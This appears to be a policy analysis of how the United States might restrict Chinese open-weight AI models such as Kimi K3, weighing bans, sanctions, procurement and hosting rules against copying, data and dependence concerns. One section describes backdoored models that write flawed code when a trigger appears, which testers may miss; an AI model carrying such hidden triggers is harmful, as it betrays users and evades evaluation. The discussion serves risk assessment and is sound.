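K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 30% of Claude Fable 5's prices. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter when the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

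The licence may help explain why the hosts weren't undercutting Moonshot. A company that sells access to models as a service must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. According to the technology blog Interconnected, this covers almost every cloud platform that resells models, and Moonshot is likely to get a share of the revenue. A hospital or shop that runs K3 for its own purposes doesn't need an agreement and pays Moonshot nothing. That difference would matter if the United States sanctioned Moonshot.

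### What officials considered

Parts of the Trump administration had wanted to restrict Chinese models well before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and drafted rules against their models under its powers over technology supply chains. Security officials considered an advisory to discourage companies from using the models. The White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all these plans.

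By July 2026, some of those officials had left, and K3 revived the idea of a ban. Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that if Chinese distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Axios. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists other proposals, including declaring a national emergency to restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models, banning government use of them, and having financial regulators send warning letters. Commerce was also investigating whether firms such as Moonshot were getting advanced American chips, according to The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*.

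AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a much milder plan that officials were discussing in November, which would make American companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. Officials hoped this would discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

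### What the government had done by 6 December

By 6 December 2026, the United States had not banned companies from using Chinese open-weight models. There was no sign that it had sanctioned a laboratory or put one on the Entity List for distillation. Reuters reported on 20 November that officials had "stopped short" of punitive action. In June, the administration was holding back listings for DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with China, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026).

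Commerce added Zhipu, a developer of open-weight models, to the list in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic accused it of distillation.

On 23 November 2026, Commerce blacklisted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They included Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, and several companies connected to Megaspeed, which rents out computing power. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce cited a risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. The blacklisting therefore concerned chips, not distillation or Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any restricted chips.

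The measures Washington was using in October already included some bans on government purchases, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). These bans evidently had gaps, since Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

Two House committees have also put pressure on companies. In April, they wrote to Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, and to Anysphere, which built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi. They asked how the companies chose their models and what contact they had with Chinese providers, according to Jones's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026). In a third letter, to the delivery company DoorDash, the committees conceded that Chinese models can offer lower costs and more customisation (House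 Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

The committees published their findings on 20 November. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees’ 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendations have no legal force.

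### If a company already has the weights

The same measure could have very different effects on two companies that use K3. Suppose one is an American software company that downloaded the model in August, adapted it and now runs it on its own servers, while the other rents it from an American cloud provider.

An Entity List entry for Moonshot would probably change little for either company. The list restricts exports from the US, while a download brings the model in. Axios overstated the legal effect when it wrote that a listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". Just Security calls using export controls on imports "puzzling". Zhipu's case is evidence that a listing doesn't cut off access, because Zhipu was already on the list when Hugging Face, an American company, ran GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack. The software company might still need a licence to send Moonshot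 unpublished code, and some customers might avoid the model out of caution.

Blocking sanctions would forbid Americans to deal with Moonshot or its property. A cloud provider with a K3 agreement would clearly be doing business with Moonshot, so a company that uses K3 through that provider would probably lose access. The position of a company that downloads the model itself is much less clear. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argues that a plain download might be an exempt transfer of "information". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on a similar exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

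The government could reply that the software company deals in Moonshot's property whenever it runs the model. Harvard Law Review notes that the emergency powers behind sanctions cover dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. But Moonshot's interest in somebody else's copy may depend on whether copyright protects weights, which is doubtful. If Moonshot's rights over K3 are weak, it might be harder to penalise Americans for using it.

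A procurement rule would be on firmer legal ground, because the government can generally choose what it buys. It would affect only companies that want government business, but those companies would need to know which models count as Chinese. A contractor whose programmers use Composer 2 depends on a Kimi model that it never downloaded. Thomson Reuters runs a version of Qwen that it says it "substantially retrained". A broad enough rule could cover Nvidia's Nemotron, which was trained using Chinese models' outputs. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. It would help buyers trace these connections but add paperwork for small suppliers.

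A rule on hosting platforms would not affect the first company as long as it kept using its own servers. The second would probably lose K3 if the government revived the 2025 plan, because no host can guarantee that a model is secure. It might then turn to a foreign host, perhaps Moonshot itself, and send its data abroad. Commerce could also use its rules on information and communications technology, which let it block transactions that involve foreign adversaries and threaten national security. Interconnected argues that K3's licence makes those rules easier to apply to hosts, because a contract with Moonshot is plainly a transaction.

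| Measure | Company with its own copy | Company renting from a US host |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry | Can probably continue | Can probably continue |
| Blocking sanctions | Unclear | Would probably lose access |
| Procurement rule | Affected if it does covered government work | Affected if it does covered government work |
| Hosting rule | Can continue on its own servers | Could lose access or pay more |

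The Atlantic Council asks how an outright ban on use would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* warns that a ban could be almost impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded. Large public companies would probably comply anyway, but a small firm running a renamed model on its own machines would be hard to detect.

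### Would a ban punish copying?

Officials justified the July threats mainly by accusing Chinese laboratories of copying American models. Even if Moonshot did distil Fable, which the public evidence doesn't establish, a ban would hurt American users first. A software company with its own copy of the weights pays Moonshot nothing, so making it delete them wouldn't reduce Moonshot's revenue.

Amodei objected to a ban on the grounds that people who misuse models are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". One reply is that a ban could still deter laboratories from copying by denying them revenue and adoption. This is somewhat persuasive for K3, because its hosts now have agreements with Moonshot. Interconnected adds that open releases made Moonshot, previously almost unknown in the United States, widely known there, and that the company may soon go public. Losing American users would therefore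 hurt Moonshot even when those users pay nothing.

The two arguments address different problems. A ban might put pressure on Moonshot, but it would do very little to stop an attacker who ignores American law.

A penalty also deters extraction only if a laboratory can avoid it by stopping. A ban on all Chinese models would punish developers that had copied nothing, and a laboratory that stopped extraction would still be banned. Sanctions on a named laboratory, with clear conditions for lifting them, would give it a better reason to stop. Fedasiuk, who favours such sanctions, thinks banning distillation itself would protect two or three frontier laboratories and harm every other developer. Sanctions could still interrupt American hosting of the laboratory's models, so officials would need good evidence against it.

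A Just Security article proposes sending copying complaints to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can keep infringing products out of the country. Anthropic would have to prove its case there, which would be fairer than acting on an unpublished accusation. But Anthropic would need a valid intellectual property claim, and neither copyright nor trade secret law clearly gives it one.

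### Would a ban address data risks and hidden behaviour?

The data risk depends mainly on where the model runs. A business that uses Moonshot's own service sends its prompts to a Chinese company, but if it runs the weights on an American server, the prompts can stay there. Airbnb says it uses only a few Chinese models, all through American service providers that keep its data separate. A rule against sending sensitive data to Chinese servers would address this risk without banning the weights.

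Hidden behaviour is harder to deal with because it would come with the weights. A model might normally write sound code but insert a security flaw when a prompt mentioned a particular company. Testers who didn't know the trigger could easily miss it. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns in the joint report that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen behind the inquiry, told Reuters that risks remain even when companies use their own infrastructure.

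A ban would protect companies that obeyed it from hidden behaviour, which is therefore a better reason for a ban than copying. But the danger varies greatly with the task. The online shop's email sorter can only choose among a few labels, so the worst it can do is misfile a complaint. A model that writes software for an electricity grid could do far more harm. Restricting Chinese models only in critical infrastructure would therefore provide much of the protection of a general ban with less disruption. An article in Just Security instead proposes admitting any model that passes neutral safety tests. That would be fairer to foreign developers, but such tests are weakest at finding hidden triggers.

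The committees also cite breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks are good evidence that people can misuse Chinese models, but they don't show hidden behaviour in a model the banks had adopted. Forbidding the banks to use DeepSeek would not have stopped the attacker.

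### Dependence and American substitutes

The committees fear that Chinese models will become as hard to remove as the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone companies bought years ago. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees accuse China of using state investment and subsidised computing to offer models at prices American developers struggle to match, then tightening the terms once customers depend on them. K3's licence fits the accusation about tightening terms, though Moonshot, like any company, also needs to recover its costs.

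Chinese models seem to matter far more to software developers than to chatbot users. Reuters reports that the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. On Hugging Face, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year, and Qwen alone has more than 200,000 derivatives, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. By contrast, PPC Land cites figures showing that DeepSeek received only 4.0% of traffic to AI platforms in June 2026, down from 5.3% a year earlier.

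It is much harder to tell how dependent any one company is on Chinese models. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). But in November 2026, Airbnb said its AI ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Airbnb may have changed suppliers, or Chesky may have been talking only about customer service.

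The comparison with Huawei is also limited because a downloaded model doesn't need replacement parts and its developer can't switch it off. Users depend on the developer only for new versions. Moving to another model can take months of testing and adaptation. A ban would force every affected company to do this at once, while continued dependence only creates a risk of having to do it later.

American substitutes have improved since July, when Axios called them "limited at best". Reuters now lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. Raschka's December comparison puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Many businesses could accept that delay, although price may matter more to them. The committees still found that the United States lacked an open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

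A ban would most directly serve trade protection, because it would remove competitors. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield companies like Anthropic but says this has never been his goal. In a PBS interview, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar said that leaders at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about Chinese models and wanted "a level playing field". An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies bring the administration a proposal to ban open-source models. Neither report establishes what any particular company asked for.

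Tariffs, the usual response to subsidised imports, don't work well on models that are free to download. A ban would give American developers more customers, which might persuade investors to fund better open models. But many users would move to closed models, at least at first, and pay more for them. Public investment in American open models, which the committees also recommend, could reduce dependence on Chinese models without taking away the ones that companies already use.

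### How China might respond

China has threatened to retaliate, but hasn't said how. In an answer published the day K3's weights came out, a spokesperson said China would take "all measures necessary" against actions that substantially harmed its interests (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

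Beijing could respond by stopping Chinese companies from publishing their best weights. It was already considering export limits in July, and Trivium China discusses reported talks about them between the Commerce Ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Uren thinks the Chinese government may have its own reasons for such limits, because it is unlikely to want anyone in the world to be able to download a model capable of serious hacking. American companies could therefore lose access to new Chinese models even if Washington did nothing. They could keep running K3 but would not be able to download its successor.
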